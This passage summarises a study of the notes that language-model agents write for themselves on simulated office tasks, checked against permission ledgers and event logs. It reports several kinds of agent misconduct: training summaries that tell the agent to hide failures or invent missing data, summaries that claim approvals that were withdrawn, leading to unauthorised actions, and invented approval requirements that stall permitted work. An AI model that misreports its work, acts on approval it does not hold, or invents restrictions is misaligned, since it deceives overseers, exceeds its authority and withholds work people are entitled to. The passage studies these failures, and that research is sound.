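A complete record is enough to check claims about what happened or what an agent was allowed to do, without a model of the environment. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) used such records to check the notes that language-model agents write for themselves. When an agent runs out of room for its history, it writes a summary and continues from that. A false statement in the summary can affect everything the agent does next. According to Chu, OpenAI found instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% and 0.27% of the summaries that two of its models wrote during training.

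Chu's agents did simulated office tasks, such as merging customer records or publishing a report. For each task, a permission ledger listed which actions the agent could take freely, which were forbidden and which needed someone's approval. An event log recorded every request, approval and withdrawal. Rules flagged suspicious sentences in the summaries, and two copies of Claude then compared the flagged summaries with the ledger and log. The main results come from new versions of 60 tasks that Chu had kept separate from those used to develop the method:

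| Model | Summaries | With an invented restriction | With a false approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

According to one summary, Ben Mehta had approved renaming a folder, on one condition. In the log, he gave his approval at step 1 and withdrew it at step 3, so we can tell that the summary was wrong without judging its style or plausibility.

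Deciding what a sentence claims is less clear-cut. Chu read 60 summaries from an earlier batch and agreed with six of the seven errors that both copies of Claude had confirmed, but found 12 more that they had not confirmed. The table may therefore understate the problem, and checking only flagged summaries may have missed more errors.

The record can't show whether a false sentence changed what the agent did next, so Chu restored each task to the moment of the summary and reran it with harmless filler in place of the false sentences. For false approvals, this cut the number of runs with an unauthorised action from 24 to 7 of 120. When Chu replaced other sentences, the number was 25. Chu combined the two sets of runs after seeing the results, and all of the improvement came from one model, but the effect is large.

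Removing invented restrictions had a much smaller effect. In Chu's pre-planned test, the agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the filler (p = 0.58). A follow-up found a larger drop, from 121 to 106 of 156 runs, but the result depended heavily on a few tasks. Many of these restrictions appeared after an agent was refused permission to act on the wrong target. The summary then contained a false statement that the action needed approval. Without that statement, the agent still lacked the right target, so it kept asking. When Chu replaced the false statement with the true permission, including the target, most of the requests stopped.

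In 46 of 64 cases of invented restrictions from the development tasks, the agent's reasoning had already linked the action with approval before it wrote the summary, often as a guess. This link may have come from a vague sentence in every agent's instructions, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one stating that only the rules or the user's request can require approval. On the separate tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while the number of runs in which agents asked about actions that did need approval barely changed (2,205 of 3,840 with the old sentence and 2,199 with the new one). Because the new sentence also gives the agents a rule to follow, the drop doesn't prove that the old one caused the mistakes.
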